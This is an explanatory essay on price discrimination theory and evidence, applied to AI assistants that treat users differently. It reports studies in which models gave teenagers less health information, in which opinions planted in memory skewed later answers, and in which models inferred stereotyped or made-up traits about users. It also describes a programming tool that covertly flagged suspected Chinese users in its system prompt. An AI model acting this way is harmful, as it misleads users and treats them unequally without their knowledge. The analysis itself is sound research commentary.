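# Price discrimination as a precedent for AI assistants that treat users differently

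## What price discrimination is, and what an AI assistant can tell about its user

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing when the differences do not reflect differences in cost. Economists have analysed it since at least 1920, and online shopping has renewed interest in it because sellers can learn a good deal about a visitor to their website before showing a price. AI assistants, meaning chatbots and similar tools that run on large language models, also receive information about their users and can answer one person differently from another. The economics and history of price discrimination may therefore help in judging how assistants treat people, though it is not obvious how much, since an answer is a different sort of thing from a price.

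For its report *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and two partners, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, had shoppers fill identical baskets at the same time on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. At one Safeway store in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Across the five tests, 74% of the items had more than one price.

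In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six language models the same four questions about quitting smoking. They opened each question with one of twelve self-descriptions, such as a 16-year-old high school student or a 40-year-old lung specialist. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription drugs that help people quit in 22% of its replies to the teenagers and 88% of its replies to the 40-year-olds and the 68-year-olds. In five of the six models, replies to self-described experts included fewer of seven basic facts than replies to novices did.

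Neither case is clear-cut. Groundwork Collaborative checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw which price, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. The check used 193 usable submissions, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits Fortune (2025), which reported when Instacart ended the programme that December that it had been meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. The shoppers were probably subjects in an experiment, with prices that depended little on who they were. In the smoking case, some of the difference may be good medicine, whereas it is hard to think of a comparable reason for charging one shopper 80 cents more for eggs. US regulators have not approved the drugs for adolescents, and the expert panel that issues US guidance does not recommend them for that group, though Yousefi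 and colleagues point out that the panel's reason is a lack of evidence and not a known harm.

### Prices that differ, and why

In the economics of price discrimination, a buyer's reservation price is the most that buyer would pay for a given thing. Consumer surplus is the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Oregon State University's *The Policy Question Should Public Universities Charge Everyone the Same Price?*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of a maker of gold-plated phones with five possible customers, whose reservation prices run from $10,000 down to $2,000 in steps of $2,000. At a single price of $6,000, three of them buy. One would have paid $4,000 more, another $2,000 more and the third no more, so consumer surplus is $6,000.

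Economists usually divide price discrimination into three degrees, a scheme that goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920.

First-degree price discrimination means charging each buyer their reservation price. The phone maker would collect $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000, and would turn away the fifth customer, whose $2,000 would not cover the $3,000 cost of making a phone. Consumer surplus falls to zero. No real seller knows enough to do this exactly, but some come close. A car dealer who chats about a customer's job and neighbourhood before haggling is estimating what that customer would pay, and Lipczynski (2017), in *Industrial Organization*, gives the example of a village doctor who charges each patient according to apparent ability to pay.

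In second-degree price discrimination, the seller knows nothing about individual buyers and offers everyone the same menu, such as socks at $4 a pair or $10 for three pairs. Buyers then sort themselves by what they choose. In third-degree price discrimination, the seller charges different prices to groups that differ in an observable trait, as when a cinema charges students and pensioners less.

Personalized pricing sets a price from data about the individual buyer. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga 2018), a background note for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as pricing based on personal characteristics and conduct so that the price rises with willingness to pay. This approaches first-degree price discrimination when the seller has rich data, but a seller with poor data can only price by group, which is third-degree. Business at OECD, which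 represents companies at the organisation, concedes that the line between the two becomes mostly theoretical once the groups are narrow enough. Critics prefer the name "surveillance pricing", which *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak 2026) treats as different from "personalized pricing" only in tone.

Several other practices produce unequal prices but are not price discrimination, or at least are not personalized. In dynamic pricing, the price changes for everyone with supply and demand. Novak gives the example of an Uber fare that triples within an hour because a large event is letting out. Under pure dynamic pricing, anyone else requesting the same ride at the same moment would see the same fare.

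Costs make price discrimination harder to identify. Suppose a mail-order firm makes the same offer as the sock shop, one pair for $4 or three for $10, but spends $1 preparing each parcel, whatever it contains. The firm is charging $3 a pair plus the $1 preparation cost, so its discount is not price discrimination. A uniform price can also be discriminatory. Lipczynski notes that a petrol company that charges the same price in the city and in a remote village, where delivery costs more, is discriminating in favour of the villagers.

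Companies can defend charging different prices by citing different costs, and this is difficult to check because outsiders rarely see the costs. In 2012, according to VentureBeat, the Wall Street Journal found that the office supplier Staples charged either $15.79 or $14.29 online for the same stapler, depending on where the shopper lived. According to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, a notice from an association of investigative journalists, the companies that the newspaper named attributed the differences to the cost of doing business in different places. If so, they were not discriminating in the economist's sense, but outsiders cannot tell from the prices alone.

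Insurance and credit are a special case of pricing based on cost. The US consumer regulator notes in the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that these prices necessarily depend on the individual. Insurers use personal data, as shops that personalize prices do, but they use it to estimate what a customer is likely to cost them rather than what the customer is willing to pay.

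Gonzaga distinguishes personalized pricing from A/B testing, in which a firm tries several prices to see how customers react. Instacart's shoppers faced price discrimination in the plain sense, since they were charged different prices for the same eggs at the same store, but the evidence suggests the prices were not personalized. Still, A/B testing and personalized pricing are closely related, because price tests generate the data a seller needs to estimate reservation prices. A seller never observes a reservation price directly and has to estimate it from many records of whether a given person bought at a given price.

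Three conditions have to hold before any of this pays:

- The seller needs some power over price. In a perfectly competitive market, anyone who charges more than cost loses the customer to a rival.
- The seller needs a way to sort buyers by what they would pay, or a menu that gets them to sort themselves.
- Resale has to be difficult. Otherwise the buyers who get the low price supply everyone else, which is why cinemas check tickets at the door.

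Gonzaga thought digital data had changed the sorting condition most, and assistants probably push it further, because people explain their circumstances to get a useful answer. It is harder to say whether the resale condition holds. Lipczynski cites legal and medical services as hard to resell, since the client consumes them as the professional produces them. An assistant's answer is also made for one person on the spot, but that person can immediately paste it into a message to a friend.

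### How information about the user reaches an assistant

A language model generates its reply from a text that includes more than the user's question. The provider, the company that runs the assistant, adds standing instructions called a system prompt, which the user does not normally see. The provider's software also adds the earlier turns of the conversation and sometimes stored notes about the user. Any of this can change the reply, whether or not anyone intended it to. Gonzaga sorts the data that online sellers hold into what people volunteer, what the seller observes and what the seller infers, and all three kinds appear in the text the model receives.

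An assistant can learn about its user most simply from what the user says. In the smoking study, each self-description was a sentence or two placed before the question, and the rest of the request stayed the same. People often describe themselves this way, and they usually want the answer to take it into account. Someone who mentions being 68 and having smoked for most of their life, for example, is asking for advice that fits their age and smoking history.

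Memory and account settings carry such statements into later conversations. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, users can describe themselves or the answers they want in a box called custom instructions. Memory consists of saved notes and material the system draws from past chats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to plant political opinions in the memory of new accounts and found the process hard to predict. Repeating their statements up to ten times stored nothing. A back-and-forth about abortion produced a saved note after eight messages, and after that the system immediately saved a single sentence in favour of diversity programmes. In new sessions, answers on other subjects leaned towards the politics these opinions implied, though the user had never named a party. Users may therefore not know what the system has stored about them, even if they supplied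 all of it.

The software on the user's own machine can also report things that the user never typed. Technical signals such as time zone, network route, software and account history together form a fingerprint, which identifies or classifies a user who has not said who they are. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes a 2026 example involving Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. According to the Reddit user who exposed the feature, when someone connected through a proxy server, versions from April onward checked whether the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time and whether the proxy's address pointed to a Chinese domain or AI lab. The tool then recorded the result in the system prompt by altering the date format and swapping one apostrophe for a near-identical character, which Anthropic could read but a user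 would not notice.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called the feature an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), and said the company was removing it. The textbook condition about resale applies here too, because a provider that wants to control who gets access, and on what terms, has to stop customers from passing it on. Shihipar described a measure against abuse, not a way of tailoring answers, but the model generated its replies from text that included the mark.

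An assistant can also infer things about a user from their wording. Vocabulary, spelling and choice of subject correlate with age, gender, schooling and birthplace, and a model trained on human writing has learned many of these correlations. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained simple detectors on the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models and could read off a user's apparent age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers use the term implicit personalization when a model adjusts its output to traits it infers from cues that the user did not offer as instructions. Kearney and colleagues found it in two open models. They placed a person's earlier conversation before fixed questions on medicine, law, benefits and pay, and the answers varied with that person's identity. They acknowledge that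 some of these people may have stated their identity outright, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of wording from that of disclosure.

Inference can also go wrong. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes a test in which a model gets three facts about a user, writes something personalized, and then sorts each of its claims about the user into one of four classes: grounded in the facts, reasonably inferred, stereotyped or fabricated. If a user has said only that they are a nurse, it is reasonable to infer that they work in a hospital, but assuming they are a woman is a stereotype. A shop that overestimates a customer's reservation price loses the sale and so has some reason to correct itself. A chatbot's provider may lose nothing when an answer includes a wrong guess about the user, and the user may never learn that the chatbot guessed.

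In the last route, the provider places a separate program, called a classifier, in front of the model. It assigns the request or the account to a category such as "probably a minor" or "possible misuse" before the model generates anything. The provider's rules then determine whether the user gets a normal answer, a refusal, or a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model than the one the user selected. The check in Claude Code was similar, since ordinary code did the sorting before the request reached the model. People at the company chose the classifier's categories and their consequences, whereas quite possibly nobody chose how a model sorts and treats users based on their wording.

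### Price, terms and answer

All these signals can affect three things, which people tend to conflate when they complain about "being treated differently". The first is the price of the service, for instance if two people paid different monthly fees for the same plan. The second is the service terms, which are conditions of access such as usage limits, the available model and the permitted uses. Anthropic's decision not to offer its models in China is a service term, and it applies no matter how much a customer there would pay. The third is the output, which is what the assistant says or does in reply to a request.

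Price discrimination theory applies directly to the price. It also applies fairly well to the terms, because a seller who offers a cheap plan with tight limits and an expensive one with loose limits is using the same kind of menu as the sock shop. Whether it applies to the output is doubtful. Two people can pay the same fee, under the same terms, for the same model, and still get different answers, as the teenagers and the 40-year-olds in the smoking study did. Instacart's retailers could learn something profitable from the $4.79 eggs. It is much less clear who gains when an assistant tells a 16-year-old less about medication, or whether anyone at the provider knew this was happening.

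The study of pricing explains when sellers will treat buyers differently and who gains and loses when they do. It also documents firms that have done it, ways to detect it, and the laws and arguments about what those firms owe their customers. The question is which of these lessons apply when an AI assistant gives different users different answers.

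## What the economics predicts when a seller can tell buyers apart

A case with two groups of buyers shows most of what price discrimination does. Suppose a company sells a monthly software subscription and pays nothing extra to serve one more customer. Group H has 100 potential buyers, whose reservation prices run evenly from $0 to $100, so 100 − p of them buy at a price of p dollars. Group L has 60, with reservation prices running evenly from $0 to $60, so 60 − p of them buy.

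If the company has to charge everyone the same price, p, it sells 160 − 2p subscriptions and earns p(160 − 2p), which is highest when the price is $40. Sixty people in H and 20 in L then subscribe, and revenue is $3,200. The subscribers in H would have paid between $0 and $60 more, so they are $30 better off on average, or $1,800 in total. The same calculation for L gives $200, so consumer surplus is $2,000.

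Now suppose the company can see which group each buyer belongs to. It does best by charging H $50 and L $30, and its revenue rises to $3,400. Consumer surplus falls to $1,700, because the people in H lose $550 and the people in L gain only $250.

With perfect personal prices, which is first-degree price discrimination, the company sells to all 160 people and earns $6,800, and consumer surplus is zero.

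| | H pays | L pays | Subscriptions sold | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Revenue plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $40 | $40 | 80 | $3,200 | $2,000 | $5,200 |
| Group prices | $50 | $30 | 80 | $3,400 | $1,700 | $5,100 |
| Perfect personal prices | up to $100 | up to $60 | 160 | $6,800 | $0 | $6,800 |

Sellers usually have to guess which group a buyer belongs to. Suppose the company guesses right for three-quarters of the people in each group. It then classifies 75 people from H and 15 from L as H, and its best price for them is $45. Its best price for everyone else is $35. Revenue is $3,250 and consumer surplus is $1,925, so the company's gain and the buyers' loss are each a quarter of what they would be if it always guessed correctly. The people in L whom the company mistakes for H fare worst. They face a price of $45, compared with $40 under a single price and $30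 if the company had always guessed correctly.

Group pricing looks much better if L is poorer. Suppose L contains only 30 people, with reservation prices up to $30, so that its demand is 30 − p. To sell to any of them at a single price, the company would have to charge less than $30 and would earn less than $2,100. It can earn $2,500 by charging $50 and selling only to H, so nobody in L subscribes. If it can charge the groups different prices, H still pays $50, L pays $15, and 15 people in L subscribe. The company earns $225 more, L gains $112.50 in consumer surplus, and nobody in H loses anything. Defenders of student discounts usually have a case like this in mind.

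### Which group pays more, and when the total falls

Economists predict which group will pay more from its price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A seller that maximizes profit sets each group's price so that

(p − c) / p = 1 / e

where c is the cost of serving one more customer and e is the group's elasticity at that price. This is the inverse-elasticity rule. If it costs $10 to serve a customer, a group with an elasticity of 5 pays $12.50, and a group with an elasticity of 2 pays $20. In the subscription example the cost is zero, so the left-hand side equals 1 and the company moves each group's price to the point where elasticity is also 1. At the single price of $40, a 1% increase would drive away 2% of the subscribers in L but only two-thirds of a percent of those in H. That is why the company raises one price and cuts the other as soon as it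 can tell the groups apart.

Under this rule, the price depends on how readily a buyer would walk away, which is related to wealth but not the same. So a seller may charge a poor buyer with no good alternatives more than a rich buyer with several.

The table also shows that group pricing lowered the combined gains of seller and buyers by $100, even though the company sold 80 subscriptions either way. Ten people in H who valued a subscription at $40 to $50 stopped buying, and ten people in L who valued one at $30 to $40 started. The new buyers valued a subscription $10 less, on average, than the buyers they replaced.

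Economists call the general version of this point the output test, where "output" means the total quantity sold. Price discrimination can raise the combined gains only if it raises the quantity sold; otherwise, the combined gains fall. Since the seller would discriminate only if it profited, buyers must then lose more than the seller gains.

Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that if demand curves are straight lines and both groups buy at the single price, as in the first version of the example, discrimination leaves the quantity sold unchanged and reduces the combined gains. Joan Robinson added in 1933 that the change in quantity depends on the shape of the demand curves. The quantity rises if the group facing the higher price loses few buyers while the group facing the lower price gains many. Richard Schmalensee (1981) and Hal Varian (1985) then proved the output test under more general conditions.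 *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature* (Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers, 2009) gives conditions on the curvature of demand under which the combined gains rise or fall when the seller serves every group.

The test works in only one direction, because a larger quantity does not guarantee larger combined gains. But Varian also showed that they rise when discrimination brings in a group that a single price had shut out, as it did for the poorer version of L.

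### Sorting the same buyers differently

Dividing the 160 buyers into H and L is only one way to sort them. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) considered every possible way of dividing a single seller's market into segments, each with its own price. Three limits always hold. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, since nobody has to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it would with one price, since it can always ignore what it knows about buyers. And buyers and the seller together cannot get more than the product is worth to everyone who values it above its cost.

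Bergemann and colleagues proved that for every outcome within those limits, some segmentation produces it. A later paper, *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026), describes these as all outcomes except the "clearly impossible" ones. On a graph with consumer surplus on one axis and profit on the other, the outcomes fill a triangle. In the subscription example, profit can be anywhere from $3,200 to $6,800 and consumer surplus anywhere from zero to $3,600, as long as they total no more than $6,800. One way of sorting these buyers gives them $3,600, compared with $2,000 under a single price, without reducing the company's profit. Another leaves buyers with nothing and earns the company no more than a single price would.

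Surprisingly, buyers can gain when the seller knows more about them. Suppose 60 people would pay $100 for something and 40 would pay $50, and again it costs nothing to supply. With one price, the seller charges $100, sells to 60 people and earns $6,000, and consumer surplus is zero. Now suppose the buyers are divided into two segments, and the seller learns only which segment each person is in. The first contains all 40 of the $50 buyers and 40 of the $100 buyers, and the second contains the other 20. In the first segment, the seller earns $4,000 whether it charges $50 or $100, so it loses nothing by charging $50. In the second, it charges $100 and earns $2,000. The seller still earns $6,000 in total, but everyone now buys, and the 40 $100 buyers in the first segment save $50 each.

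Those 40 people are identical to the 20 who pay full price, so whoever sorts them has to do it at random. In a 2013 draft with the same title, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris point out that buyers would still have a reason to conceal what they are willing to pay. A seller that controls its own data would never sort people this way, because it earns more the more precisely it can identify them. The outcomes that favour buyers therefore require someone else to decide what the seller learns. The draft gives the example of an internet company that holds consumer data. The company wants to sell as much data as possible if its customers are firms that will use it to set prices. If it wants to help consumers instead, perhaps because of pressure from regulators, it would give the data away in a form that leads sellers to cut prices.

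*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim in the original paper, about a narrower class of segmentations, but they do not affect the main result. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) asked what is possible when only the range of reservation prices is known. If nobody would pay more than $100, consumer surplus cannot average more than about $37 per potential buyer in any market. A market with a single price can reach that ceiling, so the best possible outcome for buyers does not require price discrimination.

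Real data may also allow only certain kinds of sorting. *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) generalizes Pigou's result to a family of demand curves made by shifting and stretching a single curve. If the original curve meets a common condition on its shape, any additional information lowers both consumer surplus and the combined gains. The company that guessed right three-quarters of the time fits this pattern, since its buyers were worse off than with no guess but better off than with a perfect one. So theory alone cannot settle whether buyers will gain, which depends heavily on what a seller's data can distinguish.

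### Evidence from job listings, DVDs and cabs

Few companies have let economists set personal prices for real customers. ZipRecruiter, an American job site that charges employers a monthly fee, did so in 2015. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports the results. In the first experiment, 7,867 employers who had reached the payment page for the first time were each shown one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399 a month. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 lost only about a quarter of the buyers, so the company had been charging much less than it could.

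Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate each employer's price sensitivity from 12 things it had reported while registering, such as its state, the type of job and whether the job came with medical insurance. They calculated that the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

A second experiment tested this on about 5,300 new employers. Roughly a quarter saw $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personal price, which ZipRecruiter capped at $499 because managers worried about ill will. Revenue per employer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Personal prices brought in 10% more than the $249 price, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

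The effect on buyers depends on which single price personal prices are compared with. The model predicts that uncapped personal prices would reduce total consumer surplus by 25% compared with a single price of $327, even though 63% of employers would pay less. The loss comes from a minority of employers with very high personal prices, and the $499 cap reduces it to 2%. Compared with the $249 price that ZipRecruiter actually tested, capped personal prices reduce consumer surplus by 11%. No employer in either comparison pays less than the original $99. Dubé and Misra reasonably reply that the company would have discovered its most profitable price eventually, and it did adopt $249 soon after the first experiment. But this means that employers lost much more from what ZipRecruiter learned about its customers in general than from what it learned about each of them.

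They also calculated what would happen if the law let the company use only some of the information. Under all 62 combinations they tried, buyers as a whole were worse off than under the best single price. But restricting the information did not always help them. Personal prices based on all six types gave buyers 1.4% more surplus than prices based on a particular three, a mild real-world example of what Bergemann and colleagues had shown in theory.

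ZipRecruiter relied on what customers told it, whereas Shiller (2020) studied pricing based on what a seller observes, using the example of Netflix in 2006, when it rented out DVDs by post. The study estimated that personal prices based on people's web browsing would raise profit by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for prices based only on demographics. An earlier draft, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), describes the data, which covered 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. People who visited Amazon or Wikipedia, for example, were candidates for a higher price.

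These figures come from a simulation. Netflix charged everyone the same prices, so Shiller could not observe how people reacted to different ones and had to infer their price sensitivity by assuming that Netflix had already set its prices to maximize profit. It is unclear why demographics were worth so little to Netflix when a short registration form was worth so much to ZipRecruiter. One plausible reason is that the form asked about the purchase itself, such as what job the employer wanted to fill and what it was offering. Age and income are less directly related to how much someone wants to rent DVDs. If that is the reason, a conversation in which a person explains what they need and why may be worth more to a seller than a demographic profile.

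The third study concerns Liftago, a cab app in Prague. When someone requests a ride, nearby drivers bid for it, and the passenger often chooses between a cheaper cab and one that will arrive sooner. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 million requests to estimate how each passenger weighed money against waiting. The quarter of passengers who valued their time most valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter did. Buchholz and colleagues then simulated what would happen on one busy evening route if the app set the prices itself.

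If the app did so regardless of who was asking, passengers would lose a third of their consumer surplus compared with the auction. Personal prices would reduce it by only another 2% or so. The app's profit would rise by 8% and the drivers' by 13%, partly because more people would take a cab. About 62% of passengers would gain from the switch to personal prices, but those least sensitive to both price and waiting would lose half their surplus.

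The ZipRecruiter and Liftago results are similar, although ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses and Liftago's were people going home in the evening. In both cases, about six in ten buyers pay less than they would under the best single price, but buyers as a whole lose, and the losses fall on those least likely to walk away. The seller's power to set a high price for everyone also harms buyers more than personalization does. Only ZipRecruiter actually charged personal prices, so the evidence from real customers comes from one company and a few weeks of sales.

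### What competition changes

The subscription company in the worked example had no rivals, and adding one can reverse the result. In a model that Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives published in 1988, two shops stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street, with customers spread evenly between them. Supplying the product costs nothing, and each mile of distance makes it worth $1 less to a customer. If each shop has to set one price for all customers, both charge $1.

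Suppose instead that both shops know where everyone lives and can quote each person a different price. A customer who lives x miles from the nearer shop is 1 − x miles from the other, and the farther shop will cut its price to zero to win the sale. The nearer shop can therefore charge only for the difference in distance, which is 1 − 2x dollars. Someone next door to a shop pays $1, someone in the middle of the street pays nothing, and the average price is 50 cents. Nobody pays more than before, and the shops' profits halve. Much of the later research on data and competition builds on this model.

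Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, found that the effect of personal prices depends on the share of potential customers who buy from any of the firms. When everyone buys, as on Thisse and Vives's street, personal prices hurt firms and help buyers as a group, under a standard assumption about the spread of people's preferences. When many people would buy nothing if each firm charged everyone the same price, personal prices can instead help firms and hurt buyers. Some customers then value only one firm's product above what it costs to make, so no rival can profitably win them over, and a firm that knows this can charge them the most they would pay.

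Personal prices can raise profits and harm buyers even when most potential customers buy under uniform pricing. In one of Rhodes and Zhou's examples with two firms, personal prices raised profits once about 11% of potential customers stayed out of the market under uniform pricing, and harmed buyers once about 18% did. In two other examples, buyers began to lose at 24% and 29%.

Competition also changes which buyers pay more. When sellers have rivals, the price a buyer gets depends on how strongly they prefer one product to the next best. A rich customer who likes two products equally gets a good price from both sellers, while a customer strongly attached to one of them pays more, whatever their income.

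These results assume that every firm knows exactly how much each customer values every product. Rhodes and Zhou also studied mixed markets, in which only some firms hold the data, such as one where Amazon knows its shoppers and a small retailer selling similar goods does not. When coverage is high, buyers can be worse off in a mixed market than if all firms or none could personalize prices. The firm with the data uses low personal prices to draw buyers away from a rival's product that suits them better, and it can also divide the market more profitably. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that in such markets buyers may benefit if regulators make the firm share its data or stop it from personalizing prices. When coverage is low because costs are high, the mixed market falls between the other two, and buyers do best when no firm can personalize.

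### Five predictions for assistants

The theory and the evidence suggest five predictions about AI assistants. Each depends on an assumption about what the provider wants, so a provider with a different motive could behave differently without contradicting the economics. Even if the predictions hold for prices and service terms, they may not hold for answers, since nobody pays for answers one at a time.

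1. Tailoring follows identification. Providers will treat users differently where they can tell them apart, and will draw finer distinctions as their information improves. Users also have reason to supply that information truthfully. ZipRecruiter used employers' registration answers to match them with job seekers, so an employer that lied to get a lower price would have received worse candidates. In the same way, someone who misdescribes themselves to an assistant gets advice meant for somebody else. This prediction assumes that the provider makes more money by sorting users according to what they would pay. A provider that identifies users only to give more suitable answers would also tailor its treatment of them, so tailoring alone does not reveal the motive.

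2. Tailoring grows where comparison is hard. ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices, and an employer had to register before seeing one, which made it difficult to discover that others paid less. Rhodes and Zhou note that firms often send personal prices as discounts by email or through an app, to avoid a backlash. Conversations with an assistant are private by default, and two people rarely ask exactly the same thing, so their users have even less to compare. The assumption here is that the provider wants to keep differences that users would object to if they saw them. If it were proud of the differences, it would advertise them, as cinemas do with student tickets.

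3. People who seem able to pay more will be charged more or sold more. In the ZipRecruiter data, larger companies that offered their staff full-time work and good benefits were the likeliest to lose from personal prices. The inverse-elasticity rule adds that the real target is someone unlikely to leave, so a provider might also charge more to a person of modest means who depends on the assistant for work. For this to happen the provider has to earn more when the user spends more, whether through its own fees or through a share of what the user buys. If it collects a flat fee and nothing else, it has no such reason to treat a user who seems rich differently.

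4. Competition limits tailoring, but unevenly. Users who regard two assistants as interchangeable should get good terms from both. Those with a strong preference for one are more exposed, and an assistant's memory may create such a preference, because a rival would have to start from scratch. Memory also means that one provider knows the user and the others do not, which is the situation that Rhodes and Zhou found could be worst for buyers. Coverage matters too: if most people stay on free plans, the market for paid plans has low coverage and competition there may protect subscribers less. All of this assumes that the provider cares about losing users to rivals, and that the rivals want them.

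5. A seller that cannot vary its price will vary something else. Buchholz and colleagues simulated an app that offers all passengers the same choices and charges more for a shorter wait. This raised its profit by 0.7%, compared with 8% for full personal prices, and left passengers slightly better off than uniform pricing did. Other sellers deliberately make a worse version for people who will not pay for the good one, which economists call a damaged good. An assistant's provider that charges everyone $20 a month could still vary usage limits, speed or the model that answers. The assumption is that the provider would charge different prices if it could, and uses these other differences as a substitute. Usage limits can also exist simply because computing power is scarce and expensive, in which case they reflect cost and the prediction does not apply.

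## Documented cases of profiling shoppers

Reports of websites treating shoppers differently go back to at least 2000. They document four different practices, though people often cite them together as proof that companies set prices by personal profile. Some sellers varied prices at random to see how customers would react, and others set prices by location. A few gave a different price to people who had an account or used a particular device. The rest used steering, which means they charged everyone the same for a given product but changed which products people saw first.

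| Case | What differed | What it depended on | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, DVDs, 2000 | Price | Chance, according to Amazon | Customers comparing notes |
| Instacart, groceries, 2025 | Price | Chance, according to Instacart | Consumer groups |
| Staples, office supplies, 2012 | Price | Mainly distance to a rival's store | Journalists |
| Princeton Review, tutoring, 2015 | Price | ZIP code | Students |
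| Orbitz and Cheaptickets, hotels, 2014 | Price | Having an account | Academics |
| Travelocity, hotels, 2014 | Price | Using an Apple mobile device | Academics |
| Orbitz, hotels, 2012 | Ranking | Using a Mac | Journalists |
| Expedia and Hotels.com, hotels, 2014 | Ranking | Chance | Academics |

### Random price tests

In September 2000, members of the online forum DVDTalk noticed that Amazon was charging them different prices for the same discs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, one man paid $24.49 for the film *Titus* and a week later saw it priced at $26.24. After he deleted his cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize returning visitors, the price fell to $22.74. Some forum members concluded that Amazon charged loyal customers more.

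Amazon (2000) replied that it had varied its discounts at random, between 20% and 40%, on 68 titles over five days, to learn how much price cuts would raise sales. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the test a mistake and denied that Amazon had ever tested prices based on demographics. The company refunded an average of $3.10 to 6,896 customers, about $21,000 in all, and promised to give everyone the lowest price tested after any future test. CBS News reported that Bezos acknowledged Amazon had not originally planned to tell customers about its tests.

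The *Titus* prices fit this account, since discounts of 30%, 25% and 35% on a list price of $34.98 would produce them. A random test could also explain why the price changed when the man deleted his cookies, because Amazon would have mistaken him for a new visitor and might have drawn a new discount. But none of this proves that Amazon assigned the discounts at random, and its statement gives outsiders no way to check.

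The five-day test also doesn't explain everything that outsiders saw. Don Harter, a professor at the University of Michigan, compared DVD prices on two computers, one using his Amazon account and the other unknown to Amazon. He found gaps of more than $10 on some items, and said he had seen prices vary at least a month before the test. That spring, Amazon had also sold some customers a $233.95 music player for $50 less, and it called that a random test too.

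Instacart gave much the same explanation 25 years later. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners found that when a grocery item had more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and as much as 23%. Shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. At a Target store in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all shoppers belonged to one of seven groups, whose baskets cost between $81.24 and $86.78. A price test would produce groups like these, but so would sorting shoppers by some trait.

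Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to tests at random, used no personal or demographic data, and showed most customers the standard price. The researchers' check for demographic differences partly supports this account, but they did not collect shopping histories in the three Safeway tests, so they could not check whether regular customers paid more in those tests.

It is also unclear whether the tests raised or lowered prices. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8% saw it at $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, the other shoppers got a discount and nobody paid a surcharge. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, by contrast, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the lowest basket totals. The widely quoted cost of $1,200 a year comes from applying the average gap between baskets, about 7%, to a family's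 annual grocery bill. This is roughly the difference between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. If Instacart kept reassigning shoppers to groups at random, few families would always get either one.

Instacart's first account of who set the prices was incomplete. The company said retailers control their own prices on the platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

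The researchers also found that Instacart made the same price look like a bigger discount to some shoppers than to others. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., everyone saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some shoppers and as much as $5.59 for others.

BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that Instacart promised, when it ended the tests, that two families buying the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Consumer Reports says Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test different promotions and discounts on different customers. A discount that only some people receive has the same effect as a personal price, and Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use behavioural data to decide on those offers.

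Random tests complicate any comparison with AI assistants. If two people get different answers, or have different models available, the provider may be testing two versions of its product on randomly chosen users. Those users are still treated unequally, probably without knowing it, but not because of who they are.

### Prices set by place

The Wall Street Journal's 2012 investigation of Staples followed up an academic idea. Researchers at a university in Barcelona and the telecoms company Telefónica were already studying online price discrimination, VentureBeat reported. The same group's later paper, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013), used a browser extension to collect the prices that 340 people saw as they shopped, and identified the stores where prices varied most.

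TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012) describes how the Wall Street Journal tested prices on Staples.com. Its reporters checked the price of a stapler 20 times from each of more than 42,000 ZIP codes, and found lower prices where a competitor, OfficeMax or Office Depot, had a store within 20 miles. They also tested more than 1,000 other randomly chosen products. About a third had more than one price, and the higher price averaged about 8% above the discounted one, according to passages of the Journal's article quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let’s take control of our online personas* (2013), a data science blog post.

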